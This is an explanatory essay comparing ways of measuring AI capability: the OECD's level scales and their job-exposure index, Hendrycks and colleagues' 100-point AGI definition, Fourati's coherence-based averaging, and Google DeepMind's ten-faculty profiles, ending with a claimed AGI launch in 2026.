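The language scale combines six things: how well a system handles meaning and style, whether it can use speech and images as well as text, how many languages it works in, what information it has about the world, how well it reasons, and how it learns. In the table, a corpus is a collection of texts.

| Level | Use of language | Knowledge and reasoning | Forms and languages | Learning | Typical task |
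|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches or highlights keywords | None | Text in one language | Only rules that people write | Keyword web search |
| 2 | Produces grammatical sentences | One corpus, basic problem solving | Two forms, such as text and speech, in major languages | Retraining, perhaps with a new design | Working out the grammar of a sentence |
| 3 | Reliably gets meanings right | Several corpora, some logic and social reasoning | Most forms, a variety of languages | Fine-tuning after the main training | Scoring essays, sorting texts by type |
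| 4 | Interprets context appropriately | Knowledge on the scale of the web, analysis of complex subjects | All forms, many languages, including some with little written material | Continuous learning | Dialogue |
| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour | Up-to-the-minute knowledge, critical thinking | Any language, learned from a small sample | Lifelong learning | Describing videos, structured reasoning |

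ELIZA, with its keywords and hand-written rules, fits the description of Level 1 almost exactly. The OECD doesn't mention ELIZA, but it puts Apple's assistant Siri low in Level 2 and the LLM behind ChatGPT at roughly Level 3. The scale separates three conversational systems that all fall under OpenAI's definition of Level 1. Because it grades the abilities used in conversation, such as knowledge and reasoning, it is a much better guide to the progress of chatbots than OpenAI's scale.

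Oddly, the OECD scale places ChatGPT, which is famous for holding conversations, a level below the one where dialogue is a typical task.

One explanation is that the tasks are only loosely connected to the levels. The OECD says they "roughly align", and that a task's level may change when researchers make its tests harder. Dialogue varies especially widely in difficulty. It includes asking a shop's chatbot about its opening hours and a two-hour conversation in Yoruba with several relatives about a disputed inheritance. Level 4 presumably means something closer to the second, since its description mentions context, wide knowledge and languages with little written material. GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing test doesn't contradict this, because most of those games were small talk in English.

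The six ingredients also advance at different speeds. According to the OECD, LLMs "excel" at drawing on world knowledge, and models trained on a large part of the web arguably had the knowledge that Level 4 requires, but their reasoning was much weaker. Because a single rating covers both knowledge and reasoning, a system can do a level's typical task reasonably well without qualifying for that level.

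Both explanations help, but the scale is still unclear about what LLMs lacked. The OECD puts them at the threshold between Levels 2 and 3 because they could not do well-formed analytical reasoning, hallucinated, and could not learn dynamically. But the only learning Level 3 requires is fine-tuning, meaning further training by the developer, and LLMs get plenty of that. Continuous learning first appears at Level 4. The Level 3 requirement for reasoning is "some forms" of logic and social reasoning in the full scale, but "advanced logical and social reasoning ability" in the report's summary table. The LLMs of 2024 could meet the first wording fairly easily but not the second.

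Hallucination is the most convincing of the three reasons, because a Level 3 system must get meanings right "reliably". A chatbot that invents a court case has a reliability problem, even if the rest of its answer is excellent. But the OECD doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, so two assessors could read the same transcripts and assign different levels.

### Level 1 on three other scales

On the social interaction scale, a Level 1 system makes simple movements, gives scripted replies and detects when someone is present. Its memory and identity never change. A shop-window figure that waves and says "Welcome!" whenever a sensor detects a passer-by would roughly fit Level 1. The OECD says such a system cannot attract a waiter's attention, which it considers a Level 4 task because it involves choosing a gesture to suit the situation.

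The scale is based on the assumption that full human social life involves bodies, so a chatbot that only types cannot make the "basic movements" included in even the lowest level. It can still reach Level 2 because a system must meet most aspects of a level, not all.

The problem-solving scale starts much higher by human standards. A Level 1 system can solve equations, plan schedules and diagnose straightforward illnesses from test results, if someone has stated the problem precisely. The OECD compares these problems with questions on ordinary standardised tests, which many adults would fail. At Level 2 the problem is stated in the normal concepts of a profession, and at Level 3 in everyday language. At Level 4 nobody states the problem, and the system has to notice it in a complicated social situation.

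A problem can move up the levels without its arithmetic getting harder. For example, calculating when two trains will meet, given their speeds and distance in an equation, is a Level 1 problem. The same question in words, about a woman who wants to wave to her brother as their trains pass, is at Level 3. Realising from her messages that she and her brother have quarrelled, and that she might prefer a different train, would be nearer to Level 4.

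At Level 1 of the metacognition scale, tasks need little monitoring of one's own thinking, because the subject is familiar and most of the relevant information is provided. Yet in the example, a robot has to make vichyssoise, a cold leek and potato soup with cream, for lactose-intolerant guests. It must decide whether it can adapt the recipe, get the ingredients, do all the cooking and tell the user how long it will take. No robot of 2024 could be relied on to do that in an ordinary kitchen. At Level 5, by contrast, an assistant has to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse "or similar" and email it to someone called Jason.

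José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen, who wrote the scale, graded only how much self-monitoring each task needs, without considering what AI or people find difficult. Most people would think the soup was harder, but the assistant needs more self-monitoring because it has to decide how closely a file name must match, when to give up and whether it has access to the email system. This grading sensibly isolates metacognition, but it means that Level 1 is not a set of problems that AI solved long ago. An assistant that finds and sends the file has not shown that it can handle every Level 5 task, since the level also covers long projects with conflicting goals.

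### GPT-4o, scale by scale

The OECD bases the rating on each scale on the best AI system for that ability. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and similar LLMs set the rating on only some of the scales.

| Scale | Headline rating | Systems that earned it | LLMs such as GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | LLMs | 3, at the lower threshold |
| Social interaction | 2 | LLMs and social robots | 2 |
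| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners and checkers | 1 |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | LLMs | 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | LLMs | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | Computer vision systems | No separate rating |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories | No separate rating |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | No separate rating |

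In social interaction, GPT-4o was strong at remembering what people had told it, but it had no body, no sense of identity and little ability to perceive social cues. Sony's robot dog AIBO is also at Level 2, for nearly opposite reasons. It has a body, basic perception and a recognisable identity, but it is much worse than ChatGPT at solving social problems, so the level alone doesn't show which social abilities a system has.

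The problem-solving rating comes from symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to facts in a formal language. Given a list of vans, parcels and permitted actions, for instance, a logistics planner finds a sequence of actions that delivers everything. Such programs far outperform people, but somebody has to translate the situation into symbols first. LLMs can understand a problem in ordinary language, which is a Level 3 ability, but the OECD judged them "more at level 1" in the kinds of problem they could handle, because they were brittle. A dispatcher could explain a broken-down van to GPT-4o in one sentence, but might get a plan that sent the same driver to two places at once. *From PISA to AI* simply gives LLMs Level 1.

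The creativity rating is based on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It used a neural network to suggest moves and a search program to explore their consequences, and it found strategies that surprised experts. The OECD calls LLMs "typical level 2 systems", whose output is useful and occasionally novel but stays close to what people have already written. The chapter on the creativity scale says at one point that recent foundation models, a category that includes LLMs, show both novelty and surprise, but then says that most generative AI struggles to surprise anyone.

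For metacognition, the report's overview puts the most advanced LLMs at Level 2, while the OECD's fuller account puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at Levels 2 to 3. LLMs could adjust their approach to a problem, but were poor at judging their own knowledge in unfamiliar subjects. They were the best systems available in knowledge, learning and memory, where they could apply stored knowledge to new situations but could not learn as they went along.

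GPT-4o could interpret photographs, but the OECD doesn't give it a vision rating. For the vision chapter, the authors asked it to judge how well AI performs 32 visual tasks, in addition to using a survey of computer scientists and their own reading.

So no single system had all of these ratings. AlphaZero, for example, could play games but could not write about them. GPT-4o was rated 3, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3 on the first six scales and had no ratings on the rest. That is still an impressive range, since the other systems in the table did well on one or two scales each.

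The OECD suggests that Level 5 on all the scales could serve as a benchmark for AGI. Because the current method combines ratings from different systems into a composite row, nine specialised systems could each reach Level 5 on a different scale and meet the benchmark without any general system existing. The OECD warns that abilities in narrow applications may be hard to combine in one system. An AGI benchmark would therefore need to require one system to hold all nine ratings. The benchmark would also be stricter than Shane Legg's definition of AGI, because Level 5 for manipulation includes helping a person get dressed.

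### The evidence behind the ratings

The amount of evidence varies greatly between scales. Researchers have thousands of tests for language, and the review for that scale covered about half of the roughly 40 types of task in the field. A review of 120 vision applications found half at Level 2, three at Level 4 and none at Level 5. The review for manipulation found 11 benchmark tasks, and no benchmark that properly covered the top two levels. Few tests measure social interaction in its full complexity, and there is no comprehensive test of creativity, so those scales are based mainly on examples of existing systems.

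Where nobody has tested an ability, the OECD relies on expert judgement. This is a weakness, because other experts might have chosen different levels, and the OECD acknowledges that many researchers may disagree with its ratings. But leaving out untested abilities would make AI look better than it is, since developers have tended to do well on the things that are easy to test. An informed guess about social interaction is also more useful to a school or an employer than no rating. It deserves less confidence than the language rating, though both appear in the table as the same kind of number.

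Some ratings also depend on how a system is built, which is harder to defend. For knowledge, learning and memory, the OECD inferred what systems can do by analysing their design. The claim that LLMs seemed unable to advance human thought likewise relies partly on their "probabilistic architecture" and their training on human writing. Morris and colleagues advised judging AI by what it does, and a later result supports them. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was an LLM with human writing in its training data.

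The scales also use different human standards, some based on average performance and others on experts, an inconsistency the OECD lists among the things to fix. To reach Level 5 for creativity, the top of that scale, a system has to match world-class creators. Most people would not get near that level, although they easily reach Level 5 for vision.

Hallucination is the clearest example of the same level number meaning different things on different scales. Systems overcome it at Level 5 on the knowledge scale, and the critical thinking that would prevent it also arrives at Level 5 on the language scale. But on the metacognition scale, a system can critically evaluate its own knowledge at Level 3. The OECD attributes this to its experts' different views about how hard the problem is, and says that future versions may need to harmonise them.

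One could defend the difference, because noticing that an answer may be wrong is easier than never giving a wrong answer. But if the experts disagreed, as the OECD says, then a 3 for metacognition and a 3 for language represent different distances from human ability, and averaging the nine ratings would make no sense. It is safer to read each scale separately and pay more attention to the descriptions than to the numbers.

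### Ratings from November 2024

The ratings are now two years old. They cover the preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, but not its successor o3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The OECD's experts still found the o1 preview too brittle for a higher level in problem solving. *From PISA to AI* promised an update in early 2026.

The OECD does not seem to have published a second edition. A technical report in November 2025 explained the method and added a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD had left out of the beta version. The publications listed on the project's page, OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, included no new ratings by mid-2026.

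*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper from February, used the old ratings as the starting point for four scenarios. In one, progress stalls soon after 2025, and all nine ratings in 2030 are the same as in late 2024. The table gives the change from 2025 as roughly zero, which implies that a year of progress had not moved AI up a level on any scale. Yet the same paper reports that AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. It also cites a test of precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, in which expert graders judged the best system's work to be as good as or better than a person's 47.6 per cent of the time.

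Both may be right, because the levels are broad and a system can improve a great deal within one. More likely, Hobbs and colleagues had no newer ratings to use. They describe the scenario's scores as hypothetical, so the row is weak evidence about 2025 systems.

The old rating for LLMs looks most out of date in problem solving. Models that win olympiad medals and settle open questions in mathematics are clearly above Level 1, but it is hard to say how far above. The Navier–Stokes problem is stated in the normal concepts of a profession, so by the OECD's description it belongs at Level 2, below a school exercise about trains that is worded in everyday language. The scale mostly measures how much work it takes to turn a messy situation into a well-defined problem, and does little to distinguish a routine calculation from a great discovery. Hobbs and colleagues seem to read it differently. In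 a variant of their first scenario, AI gets better at coding and mathematics but cannot transfer the improvement to other fields, and they raise its problem solving to Level 3.

Today's LLMs can also solve word problems, so Level 3 seems a fair guess. Level 4 is harder to judge because it requires a system to build rapport with people, learn from experience and work out for itself what needs solving.

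### Comparing AI with jobs

In May 2026 the OECD applied the scales to occupations, as it had intended. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) estimates what each occupation requires on the nine scales and compares this with what AI can do. The result is an "AI Capability Gap" index, in which a higher number means that AI falls further short of the abilities the job requires.

According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026), the measure covers roughly 900 occupations. Billing clerks, bookkeepers and data entry workers are at or near zero on it.

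| Group of occupations | Gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Teaching | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, and that the actual effects also depend on costs, regulation and what employers and societies choose to do. A gap of zero therefore does not mean that a job will disappear. If the index uses the composite ratings, a gap of zero also does not mean that one product can do the job. A factory job might need the language ability of an LLM and the grip of a robotic arm, and the index would count both as available even if nobody had connected them.

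The index also has the problem of comparing different scales. If it adds up shortfalls from all nine, it treats a missing level of language as equal to a missing level of manipulation, though the experts never tried to make levels equivalent across scales. The broad ranking probably still holds, since the difference between 0.8 and 6.4 is large, but the difference between production and food preparation may not mean much.

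The age of the ratings matters more. No newer ones have appeared, so "current" AI in the index presumably means AI as the experts saw it in November 2024. InvestmentNews reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread from clerical work to computing and mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. For programmers, that exposure had arguably begun before the index existed. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 29 per cent of US programmers' Python code in December 2024. Programmers also have to find out what clients want and decide what to build, so AI plausibly still fell short of the whole job, but it could already do a large share of the work.

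The occupations at the bottom of the table include social workers, teachers and lawyers, who spend much of their working day in conversation. Psychiatrists, whom InvestmentNews also lists among the best protected, spend nearly all of theirs that way. If these jobs were mostly talking, chatbots would have put them near the top. The OECD finds AI furthest from work that needs contextual judgement, an understanding of other people, complex decisions and responsibility for the outcome. A social worker who visits a family may say very little that a chatbot could not have said, but has to notice that a child has gone quiet, decide whether it matters and take responsibility for that decision.

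## Cognitive profiles: scores for separate abilities instead of levels

The OECD rates nine abilities separately, but it sorts each one into levels, and its index for jobs combines the ratings into a single number. Two other research teams use no levels and give each system a *cognitive profile*, a set of scores for separate abilities. Neither scheme has a "chatbot" stage. A chatbot's profile depends on what it can remember, work out, see and hear, and conversation is mainly a way of showing some of these abilities.

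In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) explains why a single overall figure misleads people about an uneven system. He compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose planks sag between the pylons, so that long spans are more dangerous than short ones. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80 per cent of the way on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Similarly, users who cannot see the gaps in a model's knowledge run into them more often than an average like the engineer's suggests.

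Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is safer, but the walker still spends 80 per cent of the way on the longer spans. In the same way, a better model can be just as uneven as the one it replaces. A walker who knows where the pylons are can keep to the short spans. A profile similarly shows users roughly where a model is strong or weak, which they can't learn from a single level because it is more like the engineer's average.

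### Ten domains, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who doubts that AGI is imminent, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. The definition leaves out physical skills. It also leaves out economic value, because a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

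The list of abilities a well-educated adult has is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of test results. They gave people many different tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. For instance, people who know a lot of words usually also know a lot of facts, so the theory groups those tests under one broad ability. Nearly all the major intelligence tests now follow the theory to some extent.

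Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten domains worth 10 points each. A system with all 100 points is an AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what causes inflation | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
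| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say quickly which of two numbers is larger | 3 | 3 |
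| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Reasoning tests predict people's results on other mental tests well, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that this holds for AI, so they gave reasoning no more weight than hearing or speed. They weighted the abilities equally because nobody knows which matter most in a machine, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Of the two memory domains, retrieval covers what a model learned in training, such as the date of a battle, while storage covers learning something new after training and remembering it in a later conversation. Both models scored zero on the storage tests, which take place in a new session, typically after the equivalent of two days of other experiences, with external tools such as internet search switched off.

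### Pass marks

A system earns points by reaching pass marks, so the scheme has steps of its own. For the 2 points in visual reasoning, it must score above 80 per cent on each of five benchmarks, including one on reading clocks. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent on part of one of the five, where people average 88.9 per cent. GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, the same as GPT-4, which could not see pictures at all. (Adam Khoja is one of the 33 authors.)

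The 4 points for avoiding hallucination are also all or nothing. To get them, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the questions in a test of obscure facts. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30 per cent and got zero, but a model with a rate of 6 per cent would also get zero. A system can therefore improve a lot without changing its total, which then jumps when the system passes a threshold.

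The pass marks also use different reference groups. On speed, a system only has to match the average well-educated adult. For full marks on the picture puzzles, it must reach the 90th percentile of people. In science, it needs the top grade in two of three subjects on American exams that ambitious secondary-school pupils take, which often puts a candidate at or above the 80th percentile. An ordinary graduate would score well below 100 points. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a full score represents mastery of everything they test rather than a college degree.

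In August 2026, the project's website still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models have improved a good deal since GPT-5. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, scores GPT-5 at 150 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162. The index does not show which of the ten domains improved, so nobody can convert the difference into AGI points.

### The most a text-only system could score

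The table uses the sub-scores to work out how much of this definition of AGI a system could satisfy through typed conversation alone. It assumes a chatbot that reads and writes text perfectly, cannot see or hear, and forgets everything when a conversation ends. The table gives a range because some tests mix text with pictures or sound. The lower figure leaves out these mixed tests, and the higher one assumes that testers could convert them to text.

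| Domain | Points available | What the chatbot cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 7–9 | Recognise famous faces and tunes; perhaps history questions with images |
| Reading and writing | 10 | Nothing |
| Mathematics | 10 | Nothing, since typed problems are enough even in geometry |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7–8 | Puzzles shown as pictures; perhaps a card-sorting test |
| Working memory | 2 | Hold sounds, images or combinations of them in mind |
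| Long-term memory storage | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 8 | Name objects on a screen; draw |
| Visual processing | 0 | Everything |
| Auditory processing | 0 | Everything |
| Speed | 5–9 | Move a pointer; perhaps four tests that include images or sound |
| Total | 49–56 | |

The highest total is therefore about half. GPT-4 got full marks in history although it couldn't process images, which suggests that testers would allow at least some of the mixed tests to be given in words.

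GPT-5, which can process images and sound, scored 57, only slightly more than this imaginary chatbot. It earned 12 of those points in vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that involve them, and the other 45 in abilities that a text-only system could have. GPT-4 scored 27, all in such text-only abilities, so 18 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from improving those abilities and 12 came from processing images and sound.

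Only the 10 points for reading and writing concern language itself. The rest of the chatbot's total comes from knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and other abilities that it can show by typing. This gives some support to Turing's argument that an interrogator can test very different abilities through typed questions. But the Turing test cannot show whether the witness can follow a film, and a single session cannot show whether it will remember the interrogator next week.

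LLMs also tend to do best when a test is given as text. On a well-known puzzle test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on written descriptions of the puzzles than on images of them. The models beat most people with the descriptions but did worse than most with the images. The logic was the same, so they probably had more trouble seeing the shapes than reasoning about them. Testing the models only on written puzzles would have overestimated how well they could reason about images.

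The figure of "about half" still depends heavily on the weights. Without the domains for vision and hearing, the chatbot could get up to 56 of the remaining 80 points, or 70 per cent. Leaving those domains out may be reasonable. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude touch and movement because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and muscles, but they give at least 20 points to seeing and hearing. A deaf and blind professor would lose all of these points, and nobody would conclude that she had only part of a general intelligence.

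Memory is a better reason to doubt that conversation is enough. If the chatbot could remember past conversations, it would gain at least 5 of the 10 storage points without any new senses. It could then recall a user's corrections, a procedure it had learned or a story from last week. Without this ability, a chatbot can do less than a person who communicates only by letter.

### Working around a missing memory

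Developers often make up for a model's missing memory storage by giving it a very long transcript to work from. For example, a programmer can paste in an entire program, and the model can answer questions about it as though it had worked on the code for months. Hendrycks and colleagues call this substitution a "capability contortion" and think it creates a brittle illusion of generality. Long transcripts take a lot of computation to process, can overload the model's attention, and do not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Hendrycks and colleagues also regard internet search as a workaround, for models that cannot reliably recall what they learned in training.

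A defender of chatbots could reply that people use workarounds too. A doctor who remembers little about a patient's last visit can still give good care by reading the notes before the appointment. If a chatbot saved notes after each conversation and read them before the next, many users would find it hard to distinguish this from memory. The reply works for a list of preferences but less well for a skill that improves with practice, because an apprentice could not learn carpentry by reading a page of notes each morning.

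Khoja and Hiscott think storage is the only remaining gap that needs a breakthrough, one about as big as the first reasoning models. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close the others, including the models' poor grasp of physics. On a test that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance. Khoja gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model with more than 95 points by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. A system could reach 90 points with no storage at all, but to pass 95 it would need more than half of the storage points.

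Khoja and Hiscott also describe GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI". This is accurate as a description of its score but could easily mislead people about the remaining work. If storage needs a breakthrough and hearing needs only more engineering, the next 10 points in storage will be harder to gain than the next 10 in hearing.

### Should strengths make up for weaknesses?

The total is a plain average of the ten domains, so a strength in one can hide a missing ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

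In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that the total should reflect this problem. Human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs lasting memory. In Fourati's view, a general intelligence must be at least adequate in every essential domain, so even great mathematical ability can't make up for being unable to remember.

Fourati's alternative uses generalised means. For *n* scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean with exponent *p* is

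((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the plain average. Lower values of *p* give more weight to the weakest scores. When *p* is 0, the formula gives the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores, and when *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean. A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another has a plain average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, which is 10 in this example.

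No single value of *p* is obviously correct, so Fourati averages the results over all values from −1 to 1. The table shows the effect on GPT-4 and GPT-5. For GPT-5, Fourati uses a total of 58, from an earlier version of *A Definition of AGI*. The last two columns show results from the same formulas for two imaginary systems, one that is perfect but has no storage, and the text-only chatbot with its higher total of 56.

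| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Perfect except for storage | Text-only chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 27 | 58 | 90 | 56 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 | 25 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's measure | 7 | 24 | 38 | 17 |

Fourati's measure puts GPT-5 much further from AGI than the plain average does. It also separates GPT-5 from the text-only chatbot, while the plain average gives them similar scores. GPT-5 scores zero in one domain and the chatbot in three.

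But the measure is very sensitive to zeros. A true geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of a full score. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, but using one thousandth instead would give 31. Fourati also considers a future model that matches GPT-5 in everything except storage, where it scores 30. Its plain average would be only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but by the formula, Fourati's measure would rise from 24 to about 55. A mediocre memory for stories and addresses seems unlikely to take a model that far towards AGI.

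The third column is also a problem. A system that scored 40 in every domain would get 40 on Fourati's measure, more than a system that was perfect at everything except storing new memories. Yet the second system would be far more useful for most work that can be finished in a day. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form most new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he needed care for the rest of his life. His case suggests that storing new memories is essential for living and working independently, but less clearly essential for intelligence.

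Applying the formula within each domain gives even stranger results. GPT-5's score for hearing drops from 60 per cent to almost zero because it got no points for rhythm, musical judgement or telling similar speech sounds apart, although it transcribed speech as well as people do. A person with no ear for music could also score close to zero for hearing under this formula. Fourati takes these figures as a sign that even 24 per cent is too high for GPT-5. They could equally mean that the formula penalises low scores too heavily, or that musical judgement is not an essential part of hearing.

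A later result has weakened Fourati's other evidence. GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, is closer to 24 than to 58. But Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 84.6 per cent, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. A high score on these puzzles is little evidence that a model can remember what happened yesterday, so the earlier similarity between 18 and 24 was probably a coincidence.

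When Fourati applied the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 per cent. None of those benchmarks tests memory across separate sessions, so no zero for that ability lowered the model's score. Fourati points out that any total covers only the abilities tested.

The choice of mean does not affect whether a system counts as an AGI under this definition, because that requires 100 points, and every mean of ten perfect scores is 100. It affects only how close an incomplete system appears to be, and the ten separate scores are more informative about that than either total.

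### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's framework gives no total score. Ryan Burnell and colleagues wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* partly to fill a gap in the company's 2023 levels, which set percentile thresholds but supplied no tests. Three of them, including Meredith Ringel Morris and Shane Legg, also helped write the levels. Burnell and colleagues think earlier attempts at measurement, including Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, do not cover all of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people.

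They list ten *faculties*. Eight are basic:

- **Perception:** taking in and making sense of images, sounds and text.
- **Generation:** producing text, speech, movements and computer commands.
- **Attention:** concentrating on what matters and ignoring distractions.
- **Learning:** gaining new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory:** keeping information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
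- **Metacognition:** monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking.

The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. An ordinary conversation uses many faculties at once. To comfort a friend, for example, a person has to understand the message, remember what happened last month, work out how the friend feels and resist making a joke.

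The list treats text as a separate sense. People read with their eyes or fingers, but an LLM takes in text directly. Burnell and colleagues say an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They also list metacognition as a separate faculty, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues test it mainly by measuring hallucination. A chatbot that answers well but cannot tell when it is guessing would therefore have a profile that shows a clear weakness in metacognition.

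In their procedure, testers first give a system many tasks for each faculty, which should range from easy to hard for people. The tasks should be *held out*, meaning that developers have never seen them and cannot train a model on the answers. An independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they work out what percentage of these people the system beats in each faculty.

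The people a system is compared with should be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma. The 2023 levels instead compared a system with adults who already had the relevant skill, so percentiles in the two schemes are not comparable. For example, a system could beat 95 per cent of the new sample on questions about contract law and still know less than most lawyers.

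### What the percentiles would mean

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives three example profiles, all of imaginary systems. One system scores below the median person in at least one of the ten faculties and would probably struggle with some everyday tasks. Another scores above the median in all ten. The most capable outperforms nearly everyone in all ten, but the authors would want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample of tasks covers everything people can do.

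Most people would not score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would, because each faculty would halve the number who remained. They are related, so the true share is larger. A system with this profile would be more consistently able than a typical adult, even if it were only slightly better than the median at everything.

Percentiles also don't show how large a weakness is. A system that remembers slightly less than the worst person in the sample and one that remembers nothing would both score at the bottom for memory. Testers could avoid this by publishing the raw scores as well.

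The framework still involves some averaging, because testers have to combine results from many tasks into one score for each faculty. A system with excellent memory for facts and none for events could get a middling score for memory. Burnell and colleagues don't prescribe a method for combining results, but they suggest either adding them up or using a statistical model that estimates a system's ability from which tasks it completes.

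Burnell and colleagues also judge the whole product, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and users never interact with the model alone. For memory, they assess how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. A chatbot that saves and rereads its own notes would be more likely to get credit under this approach than under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules, which test for storage with external tools switched off. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge a risk in including tools: if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test mainly measures its ability to search, not its memory.

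The profile does not score speed, because speed depends partly on hardware, although a system that fixes a fault in a program in one minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, give speed a tenth of their points. Creativity has no score of its own because people disagree about how to judge it, though the faculties cover some of the thinking behind it. The profile also leaves out a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, so an AI with a brilliant profile might still be reckless or dishonest. Anyone who wants to use a system for a particular job would also need to test it on that job.

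### No profile of a real system

Google DeepMind does not seem to have published a profile of any real system. When the company launched *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* in March 2026, it lacked good tests for much of the framework and offered $200,000 in prizes for new ones. The competition covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These make up half of the profile and include the abilities in which chatbots have often looked weakest, so a profile based on existing tests would have favoured chatbots.

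In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a simpler test of unevenness, made up of 544 easy prompts (Kelly, *Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). It checks whether a model answers everyday questions correctly every time, rather than just once (Rojas, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 2026). None of the 18 models tested got through all the repeats without a mistake, according to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish summary of reporting by The Decoder. The best models solved nearly every type of task at least once.

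A profile based on one attempt per task would not show this kind of unevenness. A model that answers an easy question correctly nine times out of ten will usually look perfect on a single attempt, but a company that asks it the same sort of question a thousand times a day will get about a hundred wrong answers. People make careless mistakes too, so testers would have to give people the same repeated questions to find out whether the models are less reliable.

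## GPT-6 Astra: a claim that AGI has arrived, and the test behind it

Legg's two-stage test and Hendrycks and colleagues' 100 points both specify in advance what a system must do to count as AGI, but the most prominent claim that AGI has arrived relied on neither. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and mainly promoted its ability to use a computer as a person does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, left reporters that day with the words quoted in the headline of Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

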